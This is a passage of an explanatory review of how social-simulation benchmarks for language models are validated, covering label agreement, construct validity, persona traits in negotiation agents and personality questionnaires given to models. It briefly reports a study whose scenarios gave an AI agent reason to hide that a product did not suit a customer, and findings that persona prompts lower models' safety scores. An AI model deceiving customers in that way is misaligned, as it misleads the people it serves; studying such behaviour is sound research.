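Models' errors also tend to go in one direction. Chetvergov and colleagues found that models labeled 29.5% of universalism texts "benevolence" but only 2.9% of benevolence texts "universalism". A demand for equal treatment of everyone was read as kindness, as was the sandwich for a stranger. As a result, the models chose universalism for only 5.8% of the texts, although the benchmark gave 10% that label. A designer who used such models to check a benchmark's balance would report a shortage of universalism that doesn't exist.

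This kind of bias can distort comparisons less than counts. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), Gemini found Schwartz values in the morals of stories much more often than other annotators did. But every model used as a labeler found more values in morals written by models than in morals written by people. Using the same labeler for both groups makes them comparable, unless the labeler finds values more easily in model-written text.

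### When raters share a mistake

If a guide told every rater that benevolence means kindness to anyone, they could all give the sandwich example the same label and still be wrong by Schwartz's definition. Training raises agreement partly by teaching raters the same rules, so a mistake in those rules can lead them all to the same wrong label.

*Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study in which Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT and human raters judge romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. The researchers knew which couples had exchanged contact details. ChatGPT's ratings correlated with the human ratings at between 0.21 and 0.35, but both correlated with the outcome at only about 0.12. Both treated negative words as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction. Labels of needs and values can't be checked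 against a comparable outcome, so a mistake shared by the model and the human raters is harder to discover.

Agreement between models is especially weak evidence that a label is right, because models may have learned similar associations from similar text. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 moral cases and choose the principles behind some of their judgements. Three leading models of late 2025 matched the human majority's verdicts 88% to 89% of the time, with kappas of about 0.85. The researchers measured the overlap between two raters' principles by dividing the number both chose by the number either chose. In everyday moral cases, this overlap averaged 0.42 between people, 0.35 between people and models, and 0.69 between the leading models.

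The difference between 0.42 and 0.35 is modest, since people often chose different principles from one another. The 0.69 matters more for labelling, because when three models vote on a label, as in *The Staircase of Ethics*, their agreement partly reflects how alike they are. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) similarly reports that the models worst at recognising moralising language gave the most consistent answers when the prompt changed.

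Pita also reports that prompt wording can reverse a model's errors. When GPT-4 answered a separate yes-or-no question about each moral foundation, it found only about 15% of the comments that people had labeled "authority". In another study, it saw all the foundations at once and used the label far too often. Those two studies differ in other ways, but a third study tested different prompts on the same collection of texts. Without worked examples in the prompt, the model assigned "authority" 96% more often than people did. With them, it assigned the label 38% less often than people did, while its labels for care stayed stable. The size of the change for "authority" suggests that the model didn't have a firm grasp of the concept.

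Pita proposes breaking a concept into parts and testing each one. For care, a model would answer three questions about a text and quote the words that support each answer:

- Does the text refer to suffering or vulnerability?
- Is someone's welfare at stake, as opposed to there merely being bad feeling?
- Does the writer take a moral stance towards the suffering?

A stated rule then combines the answers. A hospital report that lists injuries might pass the first two questions and fail the third, so it wouldn't count as an expression of care. If the model labels it "care" anyway, the researcher can see which part went wrong. Pita has so far outlined this method but not demonstrated it from start to finish. The rule's weights are fitted to human labels, so a mistake shared by the human labelers could still go unnoticed unless the researcher compares the weights with the theory.

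### Evidence about the whole benchmark

Few benchmark designers go this far, according to Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks. The reviewers followed each benchmark from the phenomenon it names, through its tasks and scoring, to the claims in the paper, and found weaknesses in nearly every benchmark. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half offered evidence of construct validity, but in some cases this was only an argument that the design better captured what users want.

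Judging whether a label is right is difficult, even for experts. Two expert reviewers read each of 46 papers using a shared codebook, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a variant of kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Bean and colleagues recommend that designers do eight things:

- define the phenomenon, including what it leaves out
- measure that phenomenon and nothing else
- choose a representative set of tasks
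- acknowledge the limits of reused data
- prepare for test items leaking into training data
- use statistics to compare models
- analyse errors
- justify the benchmark's validity

Designers should define need labels before raters apply them, because raters can't use "safety" consistently if nobody has decided whether it includes a steady income. The advice on statistics also includes keeping the variation in subjective labels. If six of ten readers tag a scene "safety" and four tag it "belonging", the designer should publish the split, because a "safety" tag alone would make the scene look as clear as one on which all ten agreed.

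Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, asks for a nomological network as well as a definition. A nomological network is a stated set of expected relations among concepts and between concepts and measurements. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea to psychological testing in 1955. For example, a theory of reasoning might predict that reasoning scores rise with working-memory scores but are unrelated to emotional intelligence. If the results show the opposite, something is wrong with the test or the theory.

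Freiesleben compares this with two other accounts of validity. Borsboom's account requires a real attribute behind the scores and is hard to apply to language models. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane focus on whether the evidence justifies a particular use of a score, but Freiesleben thinks they give too little help in deciding what the concept means. A network defines the concept without requiring proof that anything inside the model corresponds to "reasoning".

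Freiesleben recommends four steps: draw the network, design tests for the narrow tasks in it, compare the results with the predicted relations, and revise the tests or the network where they conflict. A mismatch could be due to an error in either the tests or the network. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because methods for designing benchmarks are less mature than the best psychological theories. That advice suits tests of reasoning better than tests of needs, since Maslow's and Alderfer's theories of needs have much weaker support.

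Correlations between models' scores can also mislead. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so a statistical factor that looks like a distinct ability may just track model size. If models that do well in safety scenes also do well in belonging scenes, this may only show that some models are better in general. Kearns accounts for this by including size separately in the statistical model.

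### Testing one label

Dana's scene with the unpaid loan carries the tag "safety". Following Pita, a designer could define the tag in three parts: a character may lose something that protects them, such as a home, health or income; their goal is to prevent that loss; and the threat matters more to what they want than friendship or status does. The definition leads to predictions that readers can test:

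| Test | Result that supports "safety" | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Readers choose from all five needs and may choose several | Most include safety | They mostly choose belonging or esteem |
| Dana now has six months' rent in the bank | Far fewer choose safety | As many choose it as before |
| Luis is now a former flatmate she never liked | Safety stays and belonging falls | Safety falls as much as belonging |
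| Readers rate how much protection she could lose | Ratings are higher than for esteem scenes | Ratings are about the same |
| Readers predict whether Dana would risk the friendship to get the money by Friday | Most say she would | Most say she would not |

The change to Dana's savings is the most informative test because it removes the threat and changes almost nothing else. Suppose 32 of 40 readers choose "safety" for the original scene. If only 6 choose it once she has savings, the label depends on the threat. If 30 still choose it, they are probably reacting to the words "rent" and "debt". Agreement on the original scene is the same in both cases, so we couldn't use kappa for that scene alone to tell the two explanations apart.

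One bad result wouldn't prove the label wrong. The rewritten scene might be unconvincing, or readers might think that a careful person worries about 800 dollars however much she has saved. The designer should read the readers' reasons and repeat the test with other safety scenes, such as one about a dangerous job. If readers keep choosing "safety" after the danger is removed, the designer should drop or redefine the label.

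Passing these tests would justify "safety" as a description of Dana's situation. A claim that a model is bad at safety scenes requires further evidence, as does AgentSense's claim about growth needs. If the claim about safety is true, a model that does unusually badly in the rent scene should also do unusually badly in scenes about illness or losing a job, after we account for general ability and how far the characters' interests conflict. If it doesn't, an average score for safety combines several different skills.

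## Do agents act according to the traits and values they are given?

Suppose a designer runs Dana and Luis's conversation twenty times with "high agreeableness" in Dana's profile and twenty times with "low agreeableness", and changes nothing else. Comparing the two sets would show whether the label affects Dana's behaviour and whether the effect goes in the expected direction, for example whether the disagreeable Dana presses harder for her money. To tell whether the difference is as large as it would be between real people, the designer would also need data from people in a similar situation. In several experiments, agents responded to a trait label in a plausible direction but more strongly than people with that trait seem to.

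### A label that decides the outcome

*SOTOPIA-S4* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor to SOTOPIA that lets researchers set up simulations without programming. The paper demonstrates the system with negotiations between simulated job candidates and an AI hiring manager. The candidate received 6,000 points for a salary of $120,000, none for a salary of $100,000, and up to 2,400 for an early start date. The manager lost one point for every point the candidate gained.

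| Candidate's trait | Negotiations that ended in a deal (%) | Average points (maximum 8,400) |
|---|---|---|
| High agreeableness | 95 | 5,227.5 |
| Low agreeableness | 0 | 4,180 |
| Extraversion | 60 | 4,802.5 |
| Introversion | 60 | 4,477.5 |

Agreeableness clearly changed what the candidates did, and no disagreeable candidate closed a deal. If the two agreeableness groups were the same size, the correlation between the label and reaching a deal would be about 0.95. Mischel put the correlation between a trait and a single act in people at about 0.30, which would correspond to deal rates of roughly 65% and 35% in the two groups. The comparison is a little unfair because testing only the extremes of a trait raises the correlation.

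Disagreeable candidates averaged 4,180 points without reaching any agreements, so the points can't be what they earned from their deals. The deal rates average 47.5% across the two agreeableness rows and 60% across the other two, but these averages would also have to match if all four rows described the same negotiations, split into equal-sized groups. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many negotiations they ran or which model played the candidates. Their result is good evidence that a trait label can have a very large effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

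It is also unclear whether agreeable candidates should have scored more points. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) describes research by Barry and Friedman, who found that agreeableness was a liability when people were dividing a fixed amount, but not when both could gain. Players in the hiring game divide a fixed amount, so on this evidence agreeable candidates should have done worse.

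### People in the same dispute

In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) compared agents directly with people. They reused the 248 human conversations about a basketball jersey from an earlier study by members of the team. They also ran 500 simulated disputes with GPT-4o mini and 250 each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all models from 2024 and early 2025. They then used regression to estimate how participants' own traits and their partners' traits affected nine outcomes, such as the final score, acceptance of an offer and the use of threats.

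| Result | People | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of own agreeableness on final score | not significant | −4.38 | −2.50 | −4.48 |
| Sellers' score minus buyers' score, adjusted for traits | −6.4 | 33.7 | −24.1 | −10.6 |
| Significant trait effects, out of 90 possible | 7 | 18 | 7 | 11 |

Agreeableness lowered the scores of all three models, but no trait significantly predicted people's scores. Playing the buyer or the seller also affected some models' scores far more than people's. When GPT-4o mini played both sides, the seller scored almost 34 points higher than the buyer, whereas human buyers did slightly better than human sellers.

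The last row comes from counting the results that Kwon and colleagues report. With five traits for each side and nine outcomes, about four or five effects would appear significant by chance at the 5% level. The seven effects found in people are not many more than that, though this is only a rough guide because the tests aren't independent. Personality may have had little influence on how people handled this dispute, and it is hard to say which of the human effects a model should reproduce. The evidence that agreeableness affected the models' scores is stronger, because the effect appeared in all three models at the 0.1% level.

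Only some of the human patterns appeared in the agents. More extraverted people made competitive moves, such as threats and appeals to rules, more often, and so did more extraverted agents played by GPT-4o mini and Gemini. People high in neuroticism were less likely to accept an offer, but none of the models showed this pattern.

Two features of the study may exaggerate the contrast. The researchers told agreeable agents to care more about getting an apology, because agreeable people in the human data did. An agreeable agent that fails to get an apology can therefore lose more points than a disagreeable one, even if both negotiate the same way. The researchers also assigned the agents' traits but measured people's traits with a questionnaire, and errors in those measurements may have hidden a real effect of agreeableness in people.

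### Why an exaggerated effect is a failure

A model that plays agreeable characters as pushovers has followed its instructions, and for some purposes that is enough. For example, a character who never gives in may be useful for testing how a model copes with a stubborn opponent. The exaggeration is a problem when the characters are supposed to represent people.

Suppose a designer raises the share of agreeable candidates in a benchmark from 50% to 70%. With SOTOPIA-S4's deal rates of 95% and 0%, the share of negotiations ending in a deal rises from 47.5% to 66.5%. With the more humanlike rates of 65% and 35%, it rises only from 50% to 56%. Exaggerated traits make a benchmark's results depend much more on its mix of characters, and a model can look like a better negotiator simply because it played more agreeable people.

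Exaggeration also misleads people who learn from the simulation. A tenant who practises on a simulated disagreeable landlord might conclude that it is pointless to ask such people for more time to pay, even though real disagreeable landlords sometimes say yes.

### Simulated users and real ones

In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used SOTOPIA-S4 to run 2,000 conversations in which GPT-4o played both an AI agent and its user. They then replaced the simulated users with 290 people, who talked to AI agents with the same settings. Two of the five scenarios were hiring negotiations. In the other three, the AI had a reason to hide something, such as that a product didn't suit the customer.

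The researchers varied the users' extraversion and agreeableness in the simulations and measured both traits in the real participants. They also varied the AI agent, for example by making it warmer or by occasionally showing the user its reasoning. In the simulated hiring negotiations, the candidate's personality had the strongest effects and changes to the AI had little influence. With real participants, changes to the AI had more influence than personality, and showing the AI's reasoning mattered most.

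This is weaker evidence about agreeableness than it seems, because only 25 of the 290 participants scored low on the trait. Four of them were among the 58 people in the higher-stakes hiring negotiation, so the study could hardly have detected an effect there. Extraversion was split much more evenly in that negotiation, at 21 to 37, and extraverted people did earn somewhat more points. But the simulated candidates were distinctly high or low on each trait, while a real participant barely above the midpoint counted as high. The simulated candidates should therefore differ more in their behaviour than the real participants, even if the model portrays people perfectly. Cohen and colleagues also ranked effects by strength without testing their statistical significance.

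A broader comparison cited in the same paper found a similar pattern. When other researchers repeated 156 psychology experiments with language models, the models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but the effects were two to three times as large as in people.

The direction of a trait's effect can change even between similar simulations. In the original SOTOPIA-S4 demonstration, agreeableness was associated with more points. The high-stakes negotiation used the same points for salary and start date, but agreeableness reduced them, in line with Barry and Friedman's findings.

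The way a study scores failed negotiations can reverse whether agreeable or disagreeable agents appear to do better. For example, an agreeable candidate might always accept a deal worth 3,000 points, while a disagreeable one gets 5,000 points half the time and no deal otherwise. The disagreeable candidate does worse if failures count as zero, averaging 2,500 points, but better if the researcher leaves failures out, averaging 5,000. A claim that agreeable agents negotiate well or badly therefore means little unless readers know how failures were scored.

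### One label in four situations

A trait label may also affect an agent's behavior in one scenario and have less effect in another. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) gave an agent a high or low level of one trait and had it talk to a partner without an assigned personality. The pair made small talk, argued about a refund, decided which of five artworks to save from a fire, or discussed the partner's distress over something like a failed exam.

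A language model then rated the agent's personality from the conversation. Agents with high and low labels differed most in small talk and in the discussion of the artworks, and less in the refund dispute and the emotional conversation. That seems reasonable, since almost anyone will be gentle with a friend who has failed an exam. The rates of agreement in the two joint decisions are less tidy:

| Trait | Refund dispute: high label (%) | Refund dispute: low label (%) | Artworks: high label (%) | Artworks: low label (%) |
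|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0 | 0 | 90 | 50 |
| Conscientiousness | 10 | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| Extraversion | 10 | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| Agreeableness | 20 | 0 | 90 | 70 |
| Neuroticism | 0 | 10 | 90 | 30 |

Every rate in the table is a multiple of ten, which would fit ten conversations per cell. If so, agreeable agents settled the refund dispute in only two more conversations than disagreeable ones. The largest difference is for neuroticism, where anxious agents agreed on the artworks three times as often as calm ones. Perhaps anxious agents gave in to avoid conflict, but in the refund dispute they barely moved from their first demand.

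Han and colleagues interpret the changes between situations using William Fleeson's Whole Trait Theory, in which a trait is a distribution of momentary behaviour. An extravert is sometimes quiet, but is talkative more often than an introvert. Goals and circumstances explain much of the variation. An agent whose extraversion is obvious at a party but hard to see in a dispute might therefore be behaving like a person.

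It might also be failing to follow its instructions, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it has no human conversations for comparison. The agents' vocabulary is evidence against a general ability to adapt. On a standard word-counting measure of positive emotion, agreeable agents scored 10.3 in both small talk and the refund dispute, while disagreeable agents scored 4.6 in both. Even a very agreeable person would probably sound less cheerful arguing about money than making small talk.

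Another difficulty is that the prompts described a highly agreeable agent as "kind" and "cooperative", and the judge's instructions used the same words to define a high rating. An agent that repeats the language of its prompt will score well even if it shows little understanding of agreeableness. Concessions are also unsurprising from an agent told to be cooperative. A more demanding test would check for behaviour that the prompt doesn't mention, such as whether the agreeable Dana still trusts Luis's promises after he has broken one.

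### Side effects

Trait labels can also have unintended effects. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, told several models to answer as people with particular traits, then gave them standard tests of knowledge and safety. For low conscientiousness, for example, they told the model it was extremely messy, lazy and careless.

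This lowered scores on safety tests by 20 to 40 percentage points and also considerably lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Some drop is plausible, since a careless person might well make more mistakes in an exam. But in a social benchmark, a model playing Luis, whose profile lists low conscientiousness, may become worse at reasoning about the loan as well as less reliable about repaying it. These results come from test questions rather than conversations, so the effect on a social scenario may be smaller.

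Prompting three models to be highly extraverted lowered their scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, by 4.6 to 9.4 points. Extraversion, as ordinarily understood, does not imply believing more misconceptions. Fitz and colleagues suggest a link with managing how one appears to others, but the prompt may simply have encouraged confident answers.

Testing traits one at a time also doesn't let a designer predict how an agent with a full profile will behave. When GPT-4.1 was given low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism together, its score on everyday moral judgements fell by 26.4 points, but its MMLU score fell by less than three. Low conscientiousness alone had lowered the MMLU score much more.

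Telling a model to be average on a trait also differs from giving it no instruction. Telling Llama 4 to be neither high nor low in agreeableness raised its TruthfulQA score by 9.2 points. A designer who wants a neutral comparison for the agreeable Dana has to choose between an average Dana and a Dana with no personality listed, because the two may behave differently.

### Does replacing the whole character matter?

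Mou and colleagues tested whether AgentSense's results depend on which characters fill the roles, and found no significant difference in 92.6% of the scenario templates. The test itself mostly explains why profiles seem to have little influence here, a surprising result if trait labels can decide whether a negotiation succeeds.

For each model, the researchers compared the variance of its scores on a template's five versions, s², with the variance of its scores on all scenarios, σ², using

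χ² = (n − 1)·s² / σ²

where *n* is 5. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, χ² must exceed about 9.49, so s² must be more than 2.37 times σ². Suppose a model's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points over the whole benchmark. The five casts would need a standard deviation of almost 31 points before the test flagged the template.

That is a very high threshold, because the variance over all scenarios includes the difference between a casual chat and a bitter quarrel. Changing the cast could have a large effect that is still smaller than this difference. Five versions are also too few for a sensitive test. Even if changing the cast produced twice the reference variance, the test would miss it about 69% of the time, assuming normally distributed scores.

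Mou and colleagues flagged a template only if the test rejected it for more than five of the eleven models, and they flagged 18 of 245. Under the test's assumptions, chance would produce a rejection about 5% of the time for each model. Chance would almost never produce six rejections for the same template if the models' results were independent, but it would flag about 12 templates if all the models reacted identically. The number flagged by chance therefore depends on how alike the models are, so the share of templates flagged can't be compared directly with 5%.

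The published decision rule is also confusing. It accepts the hypothesis of no difference if χ² is greater than *p*, which the paper sets at 0.05. Taken literally, the rule would flag only templates whose five versions had almost identical scores, but the researchers were looking for templates whose scores differed. They probably meant to compare the test's p-value with 0.05.

Even with a better test, these data would provide little evidence about personality. The prompt for generating replacement characters specifies a new name, gender, age and occupation, but AgentSense doesn't report whether the traits and values changed as well. The scores measure whether characters achieved their goals, not how they behaved. A gentle Dana and a stern Dana might both persuade Luis to pay on Friday, and they would get the same score.

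Human reviewers found that some of the 18 flagged templates had goals involving contested opinions or behaviour, such as a smoking ban or an emotional outburst, where a character's personality and a model's safety training could both affect the result. Others depended on personal details that the replacement process had not preserved.

To isolate the effect of a trait, a designer could keep Dana's name, age and job, change only her agreeableness, and run each version many times. The repeated runs would show how much the conversations vary when the profile stays the same. If the agreeable Dana gets her money 9 to 13 times in repeated batches of 20 conversations, 11 successes for the disagreeable Dana would be no evidence of an effect.

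### Scoring whether an agent stays in character

SOTOPIA tests this more directly with a believability rating from 0 to 10, which covers how naturally a character behaves and how well it fits its profile, including its personality and values. Zhou and colleagues had people and GPT-4 rate 200 conversations, without telling the people which characters a model had played. GPT-4's believability ratings had a correlation with the average human rating of 0.45 for characters played by models and 0.27 for characters played by people.

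These correlations are weak. GPT-4's ratings account for about 20% of the variation in human ratings of model-played characters and 7% for human-played ones. The correlations for goal completion were higher, at 0.71 and 0.78. It is easier to judge whether a character met a goal, such as buying a chair for $80, than whether they acted benevolently.

Most ratings are also close to the maximum. GPT-4 averaged 9.28 as a player, and GPT-3.5 averaged 9.15. On the hardest scenarios, people scored 9.10 to 9.15 and GPT-4 scored 9.25. Weak models still stand out, since MPT-30b-chat averaged 6.17, but capable models score too close together to distinguish easily. Such a narrow range also tends to lower the correlation with human raters.

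A single score for naturalness and consistency hides the most important failure here, which is an agent ignoring its profile. If Luis's profile describes him as irresponsible but the model makes him thoughtful and punctual, the conversation may still be natural. A judge could give it an 8 for being fluent or a 4 for ignoring the profile, and a reader who sees only the number can't tell which quality the judge rated. Separate ratings would help, as would a blind test in which the judge reads the conversation and picks Luis's profile from several candidates. If judges did no better than chance, this would show that the profile had no visible effect on the conversation.

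Believability is also unusual in covering values. The experiments on negotiation, disputes and safety tests all assigned Big Five traits, so they do not show whether an agent labeled "benevolence" behaves differently from one labeled "security". A designer could test this by swapping the two labels in Dana's profile and recording how many extra days she gives Luis to pay.

### Staying in character over a long conversation

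An agent may gradually lose its assigned personality, and some older models did so within a few turns. In one AgentSense conversation, Llama-2-7b was supposed to respond calmly to another guest's flirting, but it winked, leaned in and flirted back.

The evidence on longer conversations is mixed. Fitz and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues in which models talked to copies of themselves and followed their original instructions less closely as the dialogue went on. Simple countermeasures halved this drift. Vaccaro and Curhan, by contrast, argue that agents hold a persona more steadily than people do. They note that a human negotiator gets tired or angry, while an agent can stay warm towards a hostile opponent and start the next negotiation unaffected.

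Their article proposes a research method and has no new data on this point. The two views are also partly compatible, because an early instruction can lose its influence without the agent being tired or angry. SOTOPIA sends the model its full profile on every turn, but the profile becomes a smaller part of the prompt as the conversation grows. This drift may not matter much with a limit of 20 turns, but it could matter a great deal in a simulation of a month of Dana's life.

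An agent that never changed its approach would not be realistic either. In the jersey dispute, Kwon and colleagues found that people first established the facts, then moved on to their interests, proposals and concessions. Most of the models made proposals from the start and changed their approach much less, although Claude partly followed the human pattern.

A designer can separate drift from a natural reaction by following agents with opposite labels through the same scenario. Suppose judges rate agreeableness from 1 to 5, and at turn 2 the agreeable Danas average 4.5 and the disagreeable ones 2.0. If the averages at turn 20 are 3.6 and 3.1, the gap has shrunk from 2.5 to 0.5 and the label has lost most of its influence. If they are 3.5 and 1.0, both groups have become less agreeable but the gap is unchanged. The Danas are still in character and are probably reacting to something in the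 scenario, such as Luis telling them that he can't pay.

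## Do personality and value questionnaires work on language models?

To measure how agreeable a model itself is, rather than how well it can play an agreeable character, researchers usually give it a questionnaire written for people. They have concluded from such tests that models are agreeable, risk-averse or politically liberal. In their survey, Dong and colleagues found that some models show the same personality repeatedly under particular prompts, but that results vary widely across tasks and settings. Studies of whether the questionnaires work on models also reach opposite conclusions, partly because they differ in what they count as a respondent.

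### Giving a model a questionnaire

The prompt contains the test's instructions, a statement such as "I value cooperation over competition", and a scale, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The model writes a number, or the researcher compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers and takes the most likely one. Many researchers put each statement in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't affect later ones.

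Many questionnaires include statements that have opposite meanings, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". If answers run from 1 to 5, the researcher reverses the answer to "I am quiet" by subtracting it from 6, then averages the two scores. A talkative person who answers 5 and 1 gets scores of 5 and 5, for an average of 5. A model that answers 5 to both gets scores of 5 and 1, for an average of 3.

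A model that picks the same option every time can score a 3, which looks like the score of a moderately sociable person. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that people's average scores on one Big Five test range from 2.89 to 3.66, so such a model can appear to have an ordinary human personality.

### What counts as a respondent

Researchers test a questionnaire by looking at how answers vary together across respondents. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, is approximately

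α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where *k* is the number of statements and *r* is the average correlation between them. Psychologists usually accept values above 0.70, which long questionnaires reach easily. The IPIP-NEO has 60 statements for each trait, so an average correlation of only 0.10 gives an alpha of 0.87.

With people, *r* comes from many different individuals. A single model that gives the same answers every time has no variation to correlate, so researchers either test many models or find a way to make one model's answers vary. Their choice determines what a correlation between two tests of extraversion means:

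| Respondent | What a positive correlation means |
|---|---|
| A model | Models that score higher on one test also score higher on the other |
| A prompt variant | Wordings or background details that raise a model's score on one test also raise it on the other |
| A persona | Characters that the model plays as extraverted on one test are also extraverted on the other |

Only the first row is about differences between models. Lin also warns against treating 1,000 answers from one model as answers from 1,000 independent participants. They all come from the same network and training, so treating them as independent makes the results look much more precise than they are.

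### The favourable case

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, created simulated respondents by varying the prompt. They told the model to answer in a way that matched a short description, such as one of someone who works in an animal shelter and loves mushroom ravioli. They combined 50 descriptions with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the rating scale to make 1,250 respondents per model. Each respondent rated 419 statements from the IPIP-NEO, the Big Five Inventory and 11 tests of related characteristics.

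They then checked four things:

- Reliability: whether answers to statements about the same trait were consistent, using alpha and two similar measures.
- Convergent validity: whether each IPIP-NEO trait correlated with the same trait on the Big Five Inventory.
- Discriminant validity: whether that correlation was at least 0.40 higher, on average, than the correlations with other traits.
- Criterion validity: whether the traits were related to emotions, aggression, values and creativity as they are in people.

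Base models, which have only learned to continue text, failed. Models with further training to follow instructions did much better, especially large ones:

| Model | Average convergent correlation | Average gap from other traits |
|---|---|---|
| Six base models | −0.01 to 0.05 | −0.24 to 0.01 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.82 | 0.29 |
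| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Five of the 18 models reached the 0.40 standard for discriminant validity. Instruction training had an equally clear effect on reliability. Flan-PaLM 62B's alphas were mostly in the mid to high 0.90s, while its base version's ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. In the best models, personality scores also correlated strongly with other characteristics. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement, 0.73 with conformity and 0.59 with security.

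These are good results, but they concern simulated people. A model that portrays the animal shelter worker as kind on one test also does so on another. This consistency is useful for a benchmark like SOTOPIA, where a model has to keep a character coherent, but it doesn't show how agreeable GPT-4o is without an assigned persona. The evidence of criterion validity is also limited because the tests of aggression and creativity were questionnaires too, and didn't measure aggressive or creative behavior.

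Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the abilities models use to follow instructions and understand language also help them emulate personality. That would explain why base models failed, even if the larger models have no personalities of their own.

*MindShift* (2025) supports a similar conclusion for the MMPI, a long questionnaire that clinicians use to assess personality and mental disorders. When a prompt strongly pushed large models towards a characteristic, their scores moved in the expected direction 98% to 100% of the time. Alpha was mostly around 0.8, and the MMPI's built-in check for inconsistent answers identified models with untrustworthy results. The researchers conclude that the MMPI is a valid test of models' personality traits, but they tested it by changing the personality in the prompt.

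### A shopping questionnaire

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, also reached a favourable verdict, using a questionnaire about technology instead of personality. Its 13 statements are about whether Amazon's product recommendations are useful and easy to use, and whether the respondent intends to keep buying from Amazon. According to the theory behind the questionnaire, usefulness and ease of use both increase the intention to buy.

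The four models gave nearly the same answers each time, even when their settings allowed more randomness. Li and colleagues therefore picked a random first statement and gave it a random answer. The model then rated the other 12 statements in random order and could see all the previous answers. The researchers repeated this 500 times per model and compared the results with answers from 248 people.

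| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha for usefulness | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Alpha for ease of use | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Alpha for intention to buy | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Effect of usefulness on intention | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Effect of ease of use on intention | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
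| Variation in intention explained (%) | 18.4 | 44.3 | 19.7 | 37.3 | 59.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models generally met all the study's standards for validity, apart from Llama 2's inconsistent answers, and that the newer model in each family did better. They count the models' results as consistent with people's because the effects of ease of use and usefulness are positive and statistically significant for people and for every model. But ease of use affected people about three times as much as usefulness did, while usefulness had the larger effect in all four models. A shop that relied on the models would therefore work on usefulness when it should work on ease of use.

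The high alphas are also less impressive than they look. Lin points out that in any long session, a model tends to stay consistent with its first answer once that answer is in its context, even if the answer was arbitrary. If the random first answer is that recommendations make shopping much less enjoyable, the most natural continuation is a respondent who dislikes them in other ways too.

### Agreeing with both sides

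In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave a 50-item Big Five questionnaire to three models, without assigning them characters, and compared their answers with those of about a million people. They flipped the scores on reverse-worded statements, then subtracted each respondent's average on those statements from their average on the ordinary ones. The difference is about 0 for a consistent respondent and 4 for one who strongly agrees with everything. It averaged close to 0 for people, and was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's result was higher than 89% of people's, which is unusual but still within the human range.

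Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, extended this to 56 models, including GPT-5.4 and several Claude models. They split each respondent's answers on a five-point scale into two parts:

trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

*F* is the average answer to ordinary statements, and *R* is the average answer to statements worded the opposite way, before reverse-scoring. A person with an *F* of 4.2 and an *R* of 1.8 has a trait score of 4.2 and no bias. A model with the same *F* but an *R* of 3.6 has a trait score of 3.3 and a bias of 0.9.

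On the IPIP-NEO, people who agreed more with the ordinary statements agreed less with their opposites, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 across the five traits. Among models, the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. Meyer and colleagues calculate that bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the differences between models and 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Five models gave the same number to every statement, but excluding them didn't change the pattern.

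They also looked at 29 scales and tasks that measure personality or attitudes to risk. The larger the share of reversed items, the less consistent the models' answers appeared (r = −0.95). Where nearly all the items were scored in the same direction, alphas were 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced scales and tasks, the average correlation between items fell to about zero. A high alpha from a one-sided questionnaire may therefore only show that each model tends to choose one end of the answer scale.

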